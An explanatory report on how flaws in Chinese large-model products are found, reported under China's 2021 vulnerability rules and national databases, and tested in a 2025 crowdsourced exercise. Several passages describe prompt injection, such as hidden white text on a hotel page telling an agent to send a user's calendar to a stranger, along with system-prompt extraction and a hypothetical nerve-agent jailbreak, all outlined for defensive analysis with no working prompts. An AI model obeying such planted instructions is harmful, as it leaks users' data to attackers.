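# Security practice for large-model systems in China: how vulnerabilities are reported and what safeguards are deployed

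## Kinds of flaw in a large-model product, and the bodies that receive reports

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI run chatbots and other products based on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Hundreds of millions of people use these products. The companies also release many of the most popular open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run or alter. Security practice for these systems includes finding, reporting and repairing flaws, as well as deploying safeguards against misuse or harm, which are refusal training, filters on input and output, access limits and monitoring. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry.

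### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone pastes a link to a hotel's web page into a chatbot app and asks it to summarise the page and add the check-in time to their calendar.

The app sends the text to the company's server and displays the answer. If the app treats the answer as web code instead of plain text, a script hidden in the answer will run on the user's device (cross-site scripting). The app's developers can fix this by correcting the display code and shipping an update.

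The server checks the login, fetches the earlier conversation and stores the new message. A common flaw at this layer is a database that anyone on the internet can query without a password. The company's own staff can fix it quickly once they know about it.

A filter, which may be a keyword list or a small classifier, then scans the message for forbidden content, and another may scan the answer. Filters miss some forbidden content, such as a request that the user has misspelt, translated or put into code. The company can respond by adding a rule or retraining the classifier, without changing the model. Someone who downloads the model and runs it at home usually gets none of the company's filters.

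Flaws can also occur in the inference framework, the software that loads a model and serves its answers. Ollama and vLLM are widely used examples. vLLM has had an unsafe deserialisation flaw, where the software rebuilds a data object from incoming bytes and an attacker can arrange those bytes so that the rebuilding runs the attacker's commands. The maintainers can write a patch, but everyone who runs the framework has to install it.

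The model itself may comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Correcting this requires changing the model's parameters, which is the developer's job for a hosted chatbot. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The model calls tools to read the hotel page and write to the calendar. A system in which a model acts this way is called an agent. The hotel page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the whole calendar to a stranger. The model receives both the page and the user's request as text, and it may follow the page's instruction instead of the request. The developer can train the model to resist such instructions, and the company that runs the product can restrict what the calendar tool can do or require the user to confirm each action.

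Often no single company controls all of these layers. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), an AI governance report from CAICT, a state-affiliated Chinese research institute, notes that businesses building on someone else's model know little about its data and parameters. They can do little more than add guardrails or a knowledge base afterwards.

### What the flaws are called

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit, such as leak data or run commands. The open database and the deserialisation bug are ordinary vulnerabilities, a kind that existed long before chatbots. A model-specific vulnerability exists because the product contains a language model.

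A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer or operator set it up to refuse. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or operator's. The attacker types the jailbreak, whereas the user in the hotel example is the victim of an injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, defines prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks, so counts that use its definition cover both.

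Ordinary software flaws make up a large share of those on the public record. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language-model software and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. The study found no new class of coding error. Code injection was the most common (24 times), followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation (22 each). In a sample of 100 advisories labelled by OWASP's categories, however, 20% involved a model with too much freedom to act, 18% involved prompt injection, and 37% fell into more than one category. These results are compatible because a manipulated prompt often does its damage through an ordinary coding error further down in the software, and the advisory records only the coding error.

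I don't think this measures how common jailbreaks are, because such advisories cover open-source packages and would not normally include a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot.

 

### Why a patch closes one flaw and only weakens another

A developer fixes an ordinary software flaw by finding the faulty line or setting, changing it and running the attack again. If the attack fails, the flaw is fixed for everyone who installs the update. A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line, because refusal is a tendency that training spreads across the model's parameters. A failed retest also doesn't show that a jailbreak is fixed, because people can word the same request in countless ways and chatbots usually pick their words partly at random.

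Suppose new training makes a jailbreak less likely to work, cutting its success rate from one attempt in two to one in a hundred. An attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A tester who retries the prompt 300 times without success can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate for that wording is below about 1%.

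CAICT takes a similar view from an industry perspective. It calls for an end to reliance on patch-style defence and points out that ordinary users can now jailbreak a model in plain language, with no technical skill. It also says that AI failures are hard to reproduce, which hampers standard tests. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, rate prompt attacks as highly reproducible, because anyone can copy and share a prompt. The two views differ less than they seem to, because it is hard to prove that even an easily copied attack no longer works. For products that can take actions, Jia and colleagues recommend combining several defences, including analysis of what a request means, detection of unusual user behaviour and strict limits on what the model may call.

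The difference also affects record-keeping. Security staff worldwide use CVE identifiers to look up publicly known vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data resemble vulnerabilities but do not meet the CVE programme's definition. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has a stake in whether these count as vulnerabilities. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, agrees that attacks on models fall outside the existing scheme and calls for updating how vulnerability information is shared.

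Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for reporting flaws, also assumes that a flaw will be fixed. The finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a repair or an agreed delay. Publishing a jailbreak may never become harmless, so the finder and maker have to choose a publication date on some other basis.

### Anquan: one word for security and safety

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both security (protection from attackers) and safety (prevention of harm). Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, says it can refer to the cybersecurity of a model, the control of politically sensitive content or the extreme risks that English speakers discuss as "AI safety". He writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant. Other translators use one word throughout. For example, DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White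 Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" even in a passage that starts from Asimov's laws of robotics.

The Chinese term *anquan* covers both a chatbot that makes up a drug dosage and one that leaks its users' data. Jia and colleagues sort 523 cases into two groups, both with *anquan* in their Chinese names, which their English abstract translates as "internal safety" and "application security". In 255 cases the model went wrong by itself, for example by inventing facts, and in 268 an outsider set out to exploit it.

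An official "*anquan* assessment" may therefore have little to do with hackers. Sheehan reports that China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required such assessments to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic or social rights. The title of one draft national standard contains *anquan* twice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the word first as part of "cybersecurity" and then as "safety" in its English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, and its translators note that the draft is mainly about content. But when the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, it did so in a passage on disaster response, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and Sheehan concludes that the phrase meant large-scale public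 dangers, not chatbot content.

Company promises have the same ambiguity. In December 2024, large Chinese developers signed AI *anquan* commitments drafted by CAICT, which counted 22 signatories by January 2026. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreign readers against taking the pledge as proof that Chinese companies share Western worries about AI. The warning is fair for the pledge but does not apply to every document. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a September 2025 governance framework that covers information content, abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. If a company announces that its model has passed *anquan* tests without naming them, a reader cannot tell whether the model refused a list of banned questions or hired attackers failed to break into the servers.

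### Who receives reports

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the 2021 rules on vulnerabilities jointly with the national police authority, the Ministry of Public Security, and with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Vendors must report vulnerabilities in their own products to MIIT, which shares the data with the Ministry of Public Security's notification centre and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities and incidents. The CAC is the main internet regulator and supervises public generative AI services.

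China has three national vulnerability databases with confusingly similar names. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the US think tank Atlantic Council, traces who runs them and how reports move between them.

| Database | Operator | Main sources of reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB (National Vulnerability Database) | MIIT's cybersecurity bureau | Companies with a duty to report; researchers | Selected warnings; the reports stay closed |
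| CNVD (China National Vulnerability Database) | CNCERT/CC | Voluntary reports, partner platforms, the NVDB | Published entries |
| CNNVD (China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security) | China Information Security Evaluation Center, under the Ministry of State Security | Security companies that must supply flaws as a condition of membership | Published entries, which Cary and Del Rosso could match to information already public |

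The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service, and its role is the main reason foreign analysts distrust the system. According to Cary and Del Rosso, CNCERT/CC shares CNVD data with partner organisations that include a Beijing office of the ministry, so a flaw that a company reports to MIIT can reach people whose work is hacking. Their evidence for this route is mostly rules and membership lists, which show that the ministry has access to the data but not whether it uses it. *Red Vulns Rising*, by the security vendor Bitsight, goes further and describes the CNNVD as built to feed offensive operations, though it says the CNVD serves the ordinary purpose of warning defenders. Cary and Del Rosso also think the NVDB probably helps defence, because security companies with access to unpatched flaws could learn to detect attacks on those flaws early.

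Outsiders can see little of the NVDB. In 2023 only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number could use it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. It does issue public warnings, including one about Claude Code, a programming tool from the US company Anthropic. According to *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, a report by the state-media outlet Global Times, the NVDB said that a "backdoor" in certain versions might send users' region and identity identifiers to remote servers without their consent.

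AI flaws have begun to get separate attention. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) covers a CNNVD bulletin of 2 April 2026 about a jump in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March. In September the security company Venustech announced that it was among the first technical support units of a National AI Security Vulnerability Database (Sina, *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位*, 2026). CAICT had complained in January that companies keep vulnerability data and defensive experience to themselves, and that the industry has no agreed procedure for reporting, assessing and repairing AI risks.

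A researcher can also report directly to a company's security response centre, its own office for receiving vulnerability reports, which often pays cash rewards. Other options are commercial platforms such as Vulbox, which connects researchers with companies that pay for findings, and Butian, a forum run by the security firm Qi An Xin. Both supply the CNVD, a state database, so a report to either platform may also end up there. ITHome's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) lists 18 collection platforms, including the NVDB, that signed a self-discipline pact on 10 November 2026 on how they collect, assess, handle and publish vulnerabilities.

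With this many layers and recipients, "the company fixed the problem" can mean very different things. Four questions help to clarify the meaning in each case. Who found the flaw, and did they stand to gain by selling something or embarrassing a rival? Did they tell the company, a platform, a ministry or the public? What did the responsible party fix, and did the fix reach the people who run their own copies? What can an outsider check by reading a patch, repeating a test or finding an entry in a public database?

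## China's 2021 rules on reporting software vulnerabilities

The 2021 rules, formally the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products, require a company in China to report a vulnerability in its own product to MIIT within two days of learning of it. They were published in July 2021 and took effect on 1 September. Before then, the government relied on voluntary reports from people and companies. Cary and Del Rosso explain that the rules also gave it access to flaws that companies find in their own products and flaws that outsiders report to those companies, sometimes for a reward.

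The rules cover hardware and software in general. They appeared sixteen months before ChatGPT and contain nothing specific to AI models, so whether they apply to a chatbot depends on how one reads terms such as "network product" and "vulnerability".

### Who has to do what

Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out the duties for each group of people and companies. Both are lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. Condensed, their list looks like this:

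| Who | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Product providers, who make hardware or software | Keep a channel open for reports; check a suspected flaw at once and fix it promptly; report it to MIIT within two days; tell users how to protect themselves if they need to act | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Network operators, who run networks or online services | Keep a channel open for reports; check and promptly repair flaws in their own systems | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million for critical infrastructure |
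| People and organisations that look for, collect or publish flaws | Obey the limits on publication; register any collection platform with MIIT | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Everyone else | Refrain from exploiting flaws and from illegally collecting, selling or publishing information about them | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 1 million in serious cases, with up to 15 days' detention |

Providers, operators and researchers first get a warning and an order to correct the breach. They are fined only if they refuse or the breach has serious consequences. The fines are small for a large company; 500,000 yuan is about $74,000.

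A company that runs a chatbot usually belongs in at least two rows, because it provides the app that people install and operates the servers behind it. If it finds a flaw in someone else's component, such as the inference framework that serves its model, it must notify the component's maker. According to the law firm Garrigues, it must do so immediately.

The rules restrict publication more than is customary in coordinated disclosure elsewhere. A researcher may not publish a flaw in a product before the provider has dealt with it. A researcher who thinks the public needs an earlier warning must assess the matter with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which decide on publication. The researcher must publish a remedy or precaution along with the flaw and must not exaggerate the danger. During major national events, publication needs police approval. The rules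 also forbid releasing programs made specifically for attacks. Cary and Del Rosso take this to cover proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to show that a flaw is real and defenders use to test their own systems.

The rules forbid anyone to give undisclosed details of a vulnerability to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. A researcher in Hangzhou may therefore write to Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but may not ask a friend at Google to look at it first. The ban also covers neutral foreign coordinators, such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which researchers elsewhere often turn to when a flaw affects dozens of companies. It is therefore broader than one reading in Schneier on Security's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), according to which it merely blocks the trade in cyber-weapons, since researchers can still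 tell the maker.

According to Duan and Xie, Article 4 bans collecting, selling or publishing vulnerability information only when this is done *unlawfully*. Some early summaries made the rules sound harsher. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, for example, left out that condition and described these activities as illegal. Without the condition, ordinary bug hunting would be an offence, even though the same rules encourage companies to pay for it.

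### Whether an independent researcher must report to MIIT

Commentators disagree about whether the rules require researchers to report vulnerabilities to the government. According to Schneier on Security, anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must do so, and Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) also describes notification as a requirement for researchers.

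The rules encourage outsiders to report flaws but don't require them to. Under Article 6, which HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* gives in English, the state "encourages" organisations and individuals to report flaws to the provider. Duan and Xie list four official destinations for an outsider's report, including MIIT's platform and CNCERT/CC's, under activities that the rules encourage, with no penalty for staying silent. The 2019 draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), also only encouraged third parties to report to national databases, so the wording was not an accident of late drafting.

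The rules do not require an independent researcher to report a flaw to MIIT. But once the researcher tells a provider in China, the provider must report it to MIIT within two days. The researcher can therefore keep the flaw from MIIT only by also keeping it from the provider, which leaves it unfixed.

Cary and Del Rosso write more cautiously, in a footnote, that researchers who find flaws in other companies' code also seem to have to report them, and they cite a news article on the punishment of Alibaba Cloud over Log4j. They also describe the provider's duty as covering products that a company uses, whereas Duan and Xie confine it to products that the company provides. The two versions often lead to the same result in software, because a company that builds a free library into a product it sells is also providing the library's flaws.

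### Log4j and the suspension of Alibaba Cloud

Log4j is a free library that programs use to keep logs, maintained by a team at the Apache Software Foundation. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately emailed Apache about a severe flaw in it, which became known as Log4Shell. Attackers could exploit it in many ways, including by sending a chat message on a Minecraft server. By some estimates, a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable. On 9 December, Chen wrote to Apache again to warn that people on security forums were already discussing the bug.

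Later that month MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022) write in *Dragon Tails*, a study for the Atlantic Council, that MIIT did this because the company had not promptly told it about the vulnerability, and Alibaba Cloud's own statement supports this. Scott and colleagues find it hard to fault Chen by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. He privately told the people who could fix the library, and kept them informed when word of the vulnerability began to leak.

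The legal basis for the suspension is still unclear. Some press reports presented it as enforcement of the 2021 rules, which had been in force for less than four months. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that MIIT more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract, and reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* also suggested this. The contract explanation fits the punishment better, because removal from a partnership is not among the penalties that Duan and Xie list. Alibaba was already in trouble with the government, which had fined it $2.8 billion that April for antitrust violations.

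The episode therefore doesn't show that independent researchers must report. If Alibaba Cloud's own products contained Log4j, which is likely because the library is so widely used, the company was a provider of the flawed code and had to report the flaw to MIIT by about 26 November. If MIIT was enforcing a contract, it didn't need to rely on a general duty to report. A researcher at a Chinese company may still conclude that telling only the foreign maker is risky for the employer.

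Scott and colleagues tried to measure whether such worries reduced the flow of research from Chinese teams, which had long been among the most productive finders of flaws in foreign software. They examined public records of who reported flaws to Microsoft, Red Hat and a selection of open-source projects before and after the rules. They found that national regulation can affect the supply of reports, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than one might expect. Cary and Del Rosso point out that, in the same study, reports from certain Chinese companies had already fallen sharply after the United States put them on a trade blacklist. The study appeared in September 2022, so it covers at most the first year of the rules.

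### Where a report goes after MIIT

Under Article 7, MIIT shares reports with the Ministry of Public Security and CNCERT/CC, though it is not clear how soon. Partner organisations then receive the data through CNCERT/CC's database, the CNVD, and build it into security products and services. Cary and Del Rosso's central argument depends on who those partners are.

They name the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and Beijing Topsec, a Chinese military contractor that investigators have linked to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem. They also name an "attack and defence" centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has ties to military hacking campaigns. Intelligence services need a steady supply of new flaws because companies patch old ones. A rule that gives the state flaws before a patch exists would be very useful to hackers who could obtain them.

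Cary and Del Rosso support this with three other findings. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix) and called the rise a "likely" result of the 2021 rules. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future published evidence that the Ministry of State Security's own vulnerability database, the CNNVD, was holding back severe flaws for use in attacks. Cary and Del Rosso also counted 151 security companies that must supply the CNNVD with flaws. Together, these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and deliver at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. They think the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws for offensive use.

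The most detailed evidence is on the CNNVD, but it concerns a separate arrangement that does not depend on the 2021 rules. Recorded Future's findings predate the rules by four years. Microsoft's observation is from the right period but covers less than a year, which Cary and Del Rosso warn is not enough to establish a trend. A rise in zero-days could also have other causes, such as more hackers or better detection. None of this evidence shows a specific flaw being reported by a company to MIIT and then used in an attack.

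The system may also work less smoothly in practice than its design suggests. After the rules took effect, the CNVD published fewer vulnerabilities, and its entries on industrial control systems nearly stopped in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso attribute this to the CNVD waiting for patches. They also suspect friction between agencies, because mandatory reporting to MIIT undercut the older voluntary databases.

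The official case for the rules is that they protect networks. MIIT presented the 2019 draft as a way to implement the Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of vulnerabilities, and much of the final text fits that purpose. Companies must accept reports, fix flaws and help users install the fixes, and many companies around the world do none of this reliably. A central body that learns of a flaw early can warn a power station or a hospital before attackers exploit it. The CNVD has 38 further organisations tasked with helping defenders use its data. Officials can also cite Article 32 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which allows government departments to use information from their cybersecurity work "solely for the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity" (CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

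Article 32 would rule out the use that Cary and Del Rosso fear, unless officials count hacking a foreign rival as "safeguarding cybersecurity". Outsiders cannot check whether they do. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that other governments also keep some flaws for their own spies. The United States, however, has no general law requiring companies to report every flaw in their products to the government first; companies there get most of their reports from researchers who volunteer them.

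### What later law adds

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. A new article on AI, which received most of the press attention, commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, but it gives companies no new duty to report flaws in models. Other articles matter more to a company whose chatbot has a security vulnerability.

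Article 24 requires providers of network products and services to act immediately on "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks", inform users promptly and report to the authorities. It is broader than the 2021 rules, which cover only products and only vulnerabilities. It is also vaguer, since it requires a prompt report "in accordance with regulations" but doesn't set a number of days.

The possible fines have grown. A provider that fails to fix or report a flaw still faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the breach. The fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the consequences are severe, such as a large data leak. In exceptionally severe cases it can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), twenty times the maximum that Duan and Xie reported for providers in 2021. Someone who publishes vulnerability information in breach of national rules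 can be fined up to 1 million yuan and, in serious cases, lose a business licence.

Chinese law treats vulnerabilities separately from incidents, which are events that damage a system or its data. Article 27 requires network operators to have an emergency plan, activate it when an incident occurs and report the incident. Article 44 requires operators to take immediate remedial measures, tell users and report to the authorities when personal data has leaked or may have leaked.

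The CAC's national measures on incident reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, require an ordinary network operator to report any incident ranked "relatively major" or worse to the CAC's provincial office within four hours. A leak of personal information about more than a million people meets that threshold.

### A data leak and a jailbreak on the calendar

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot with three million users. At 10 a.m. on Monday 2 March 2026 a researcher in Shanghai emails the company to say that anyone on the internet can read the chatbot's database, including names and conversations, without a password.

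As the operator of the server, the company must check the claim immediately and close the database. It must also keep a record of the email for at least six months. If its logs show at noon that strangers have copied the data of two million users, the company has an incident, which it must report to the provincial CAC office by 4 p.m. It must also inform its users promptly. Even if the logs were inconclusive, Article 44 would require the company to tell them, because a leak might have occurred.

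The two-day deadline for reporting to MIIT falls on Wednesday 4 March, but it is unclear whether it applies. The company misconfigured its own server, so it is a network operator with a flaw in its system, and Duan and Xie list no duty for operators to report flaws to MIIT. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, however, applies the two-day requirement to operators. If the flaw were in software that the company also supplies to customers, the company would be a provider and would have to report under either reading. A cautious company would file the report by Wednesday anyway, since Article 24 requires prompt reporting for services and filing is a small burden compared with the possible fine.

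Researchers have fewer options than companies. They may not publish details of flaws in systems that an operator is currently using, and Duan and Xie mention no exception for flaws the operator has repaired. A researcher who publishes on the argument that a repaired flaw is no longer a flaw would be taking a risk. The rules do not bind researchers outside China, who can publish on their own terms, as happened with DeepSeek's exposed database in January 2025.

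The Monday email could instead contain a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the same chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. In this case, the server is secure and no data has leaked.

A prompt that makes the product do what its owner did not permit is arguably a reportable vulnerability. The rules use the Chinese term *anquan loudong*, and *anquan* covers harmful content as well as hacking, so the wording does not exclude such prompts.

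The duties that follow, however, fit a jailbreak badly. A provider must verify the flaw, determine its scope, fix it and, if necessary, help users with measures such as software or firmware upgrades. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to upgrade, and the company cannot show that it has eliminated the jailbreak. Cary and Del Rosso explain the term as "flaws in code that attackers can exploit", which also leaves out a weakness that comes from training. The 2021 rules are therefore better read as not requiring the company to report the jailbreak to MIIT by Wednesday, though a regulator could interpret the wording differently.

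A jailbreak may still trigger other duties. It could well be one of the "other risks" in Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. A company that finds a jailbreak producing such content should therefore block the prompt and start on a more lasting fix, and it probably has to report the content. Neither text sets a deadline in hours or days.

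Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability also affects what researchers may share. If it does, the rules bar a Chinese university team from showing an unpublished jailbreak to a colleague in Singapore until the model's developer has dealt with it. Otherwise, the team may share it, subject to any other law that covers the content.

Prompt injection is a clearer case when the model can use tools. The hidden instruction on the hotel's web page lets an attacker take data without permission, and the company can block the theft by restricting the calendar tool, so this looks much more like the flaws the rules were written for. The National AI Security Vulnerability Database could make such distinctions easier if its operators publish what they accept, but a database alone would not create a duty to report.

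### What reaches the public record

Some of the flaws that companies report to MIIT later become public. The best recent count is in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which uses Chinese companies as a comparison group for US companies that had early access to an AI model for finding flaws. Its data set has 2,099 vulnerabilities of Chinese firms published from October 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 94% have a CVE identifier and appear in the US National Vulnerability Database, and the other 122 appear only in the CNVD.

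China's secrecy rules have therefore not produced a separate public record that foreigners overlook. The number of flaws that appear only in the CNVD has dropped from about 33 a month in 2024 to about ten. Much of the record also exists without vendors' help, since VulDB, an independent service, issued 44% of the Chinese firms' CVE identifiers on behalf of researchers.

Publication also continued in 2026. Chinese vendors issued identifiers for an average of 62 flaws a month from April to September, up from 46 in the previous six months, and the number of flaws credited to independent researchers rose from 113 to 142 a month. Mosk checked these figures for signs that China had tightened its policy that spring and found none.

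The count covers all kinds of software and devices, and makers of home routers dominate it. Tenda alone averaged more than 41 flaws a month between January 2024 and March 2026. From June to September 2026, Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance together averaged about four a month. Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu AI is among the 27 firms that Mosk names. These low numbers don't measure how safe a chatbot is, because a company can repair its own chatbot server without telling anyone outside, whereas router owners need an identifier to know which update to install.

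The credits also hint at which flaws are missing from the public record. Of the Chinese entries up to March 2026, Mosk could attribute only 0.2% to the vendor's own staff, compared with 13.3% for the US firms in the study. About 72% credit outside people or organisations, and the rest name no finder. Chinese companies surely find more of their own flaws than that, and some of the unnamed finders will be employees. But a company that finds a flaw itself can report it to MIIT, repair it and never mention it in public. Mosk concedes that the authorities may also have withheld flaws that never reached any public database, which no public data could reveal.

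## The 2025 public test of fifteen Chinese AI products

In September 2025, the organisers of China's first large public test of AI products announced that invited outside testers had found 281 vulnerabilities in 15 products from ten companies. The organisers classed 177 of these as model-specific. The figures come from press articles that other outlets republished.

The method is called crowdsourced testing (*zhongce* in Chinese). The organiser usually names the products that testers may attack and the methods they may not use, such as flooding a server that real customers depend on. Testers otherwise choose their own methods, and they report each flaw separately with the steps needed to repeat the attack. Reviewers repeat the attack, discard duplicate reports and pass the rest to the company. Testers often earn money or points for each accepted report, much as in the permanent reward programmes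 that some companies run.

Outsiders try things that a product's developers didn't think of, and they attack the whole product, including its app, filters and tools. But paying per report favours flaws that are quick to find and easy to prove. A tester who spends two weeks on a difficult attack and fails earns nothing, and the organiser may never learn that the product withstood it.

### What the testers found

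Testers found 281 vulnerabilities in the fifteen products, of which 177 (63%) were model-specific and 104 were ordinary. The average was about 19 per product, roughly 12 model-specific and 7 ordinary.

The press articles list five types of flaw. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Improper output | A chatbot's answer contains a line of web code, and the app runs the code and opens a pop-up box instead of displaying the text |
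| Information leakage | A user asks a shop's chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions, and it prints them, including an internal discount rule |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text on a recipe page tells any AI to end its summary with praise for turnips, and the chatbot does so |
| Unlimited resource consumption | A user asks for the word "hello" a million times, and the server keeps generating it at the company's expense because nobody set a limit |
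| Ordinary software flaws | A tester changes the number at the end of a link from 1001 to 1002 and sees a conversation from another test account |

"Improper output" could mean that software handles a model's answer carelessly, as in the pop-up example and a similar OWASP category. It could also mean that a chatbot produces forbidden content after a jailbreak. Jailbreaks could instead have been counted under prompt injection, where OWASP puts them, so the total of 177 doesn't show how many the testers found.

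The model-specific share also depends on how the reviewers handled duplicates. Two reports of an ordinary flaw are duplicates if the same repair fixes both. Prompts have no such simple rule, so three wordings of a trick might count as one vulnerability or as three. If the reviewers had counted three wordings of every trick separately, merging them would cut the model-specific count from 177 to 59 and the share from 63% to 36%.

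Even with perfect counting, the 63% would describe what the testers reported, not necessarily what the products contain. Testers probably try prompts early, and prompting requires no access to source code. The GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied have the opposite bias.

### Why nobody can check the ranking

The press articles say four products had fewer flaws: Tencent Hunyuan, Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan (Ernie Bot in English), Alibaba's Tongyi and Zhipu Qingyan. To check this, an outsider would need to know the number and severity of flaws in each product and how much testing each received.

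Chance alone could put four products ahead of the others. If all 15 were equally secure and testers found flaws independently of one another, at the same average rate in each product, the counts would still vary around the average of 18.7 with a standard deviation of about 4.3 (the square root of 18.7). The best and worst products would typically differ by about 15 flaws. Only the actual counts would show whether the four products' lead was larger than chance would produce.

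Counting vulnerabilities without their severity can also rank products in the wrong order, since five flaws that each expose users' conversations are worse than twenty that each open a harmless pop-up. China's public databases give severity for ordinary software. For example, the CNVD's weekly bulletin for 12 to 18 May 2025 lists 363 new vulnerabilities (181 high-severity, 166 medium and 16 low) and flags 273 of them as zero-days. The press articles on the AI test do not break down its 281 vulnerabilities this way.

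Model-specific flaws can be graded too, though it is harder. Jia and colleagues propose grading the risks of language models as high, medium or low, using a modified version of DREAD, a scheme that originated at Microsoft. In the original, an assessor scores a flaw on the damage it could do, how reliably an attack can be repeated, how easy the attack is, how many users it affects and how easily someone could discover the flaw. The turnip prompt would score low on damage, but the same technique would score much higher against an assistant that can send a user's calendar to a stranger.

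Testing effort may be the biggest reason some products had more reported flaws than others. If sixty people attack one chatbot and six attack another, the first will probably have more reported flaws even if it is safer. An app that reads files, searches the web and runs code also gives testers more to attack than one that only answers questions. A product may also have few flaws left because its company had already paid outsiders to find them, and the company would deserve credit for that.

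Organisers can estimate how many flaws the testers missed if they keep duplicate reports. Suppose two teams test the same product independently. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws, so the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, as is usual in software, but it is still more informative than a count of the flaws found.

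### China Telecom's scan of six models

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone and internet company, scanned six base models, which companies use to build their products. The best scored 77, presumably out of 100, and some scored below 60, the usual pass mark in Chinese schools.

A scan normally sends the same set of attacks to every model and grades the answers. This avoids the unequal effort of crowdsourced testing, so a scan can better support a ranking. The ranking still depends on which attacks the tester chose, how much each one counts and who or what judges the answers. A tester who adds fifty questions about politically sensitive content to a list of fifty prompt injections could reverse the order of two models. A score of 77 means that 23% of attacks succeeded only if every attack counted equally and the judge marked each as a pass or a fail.

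The scores cover only six models, and these are base models rather than finished products. A weak model with good filters and tightly restricted tools may do less harm than a stronger model with access to a user's email. The scores are therefore hard to compare with the public test's results, even if some of the same companies' models appear in both.

China Telecom has a commercial interest in the result. It sells cloud and security services and develops its own language models, so it can gain from customers' worries about AI security and from rival models' low scores. It also helps shape what customers expect. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) reports that, during the 2025 National Cybersecurity Awareness Week, China Telecom released a paper on the risks and governance of AI agents with partners including Huawei, Ant Group and a research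 institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

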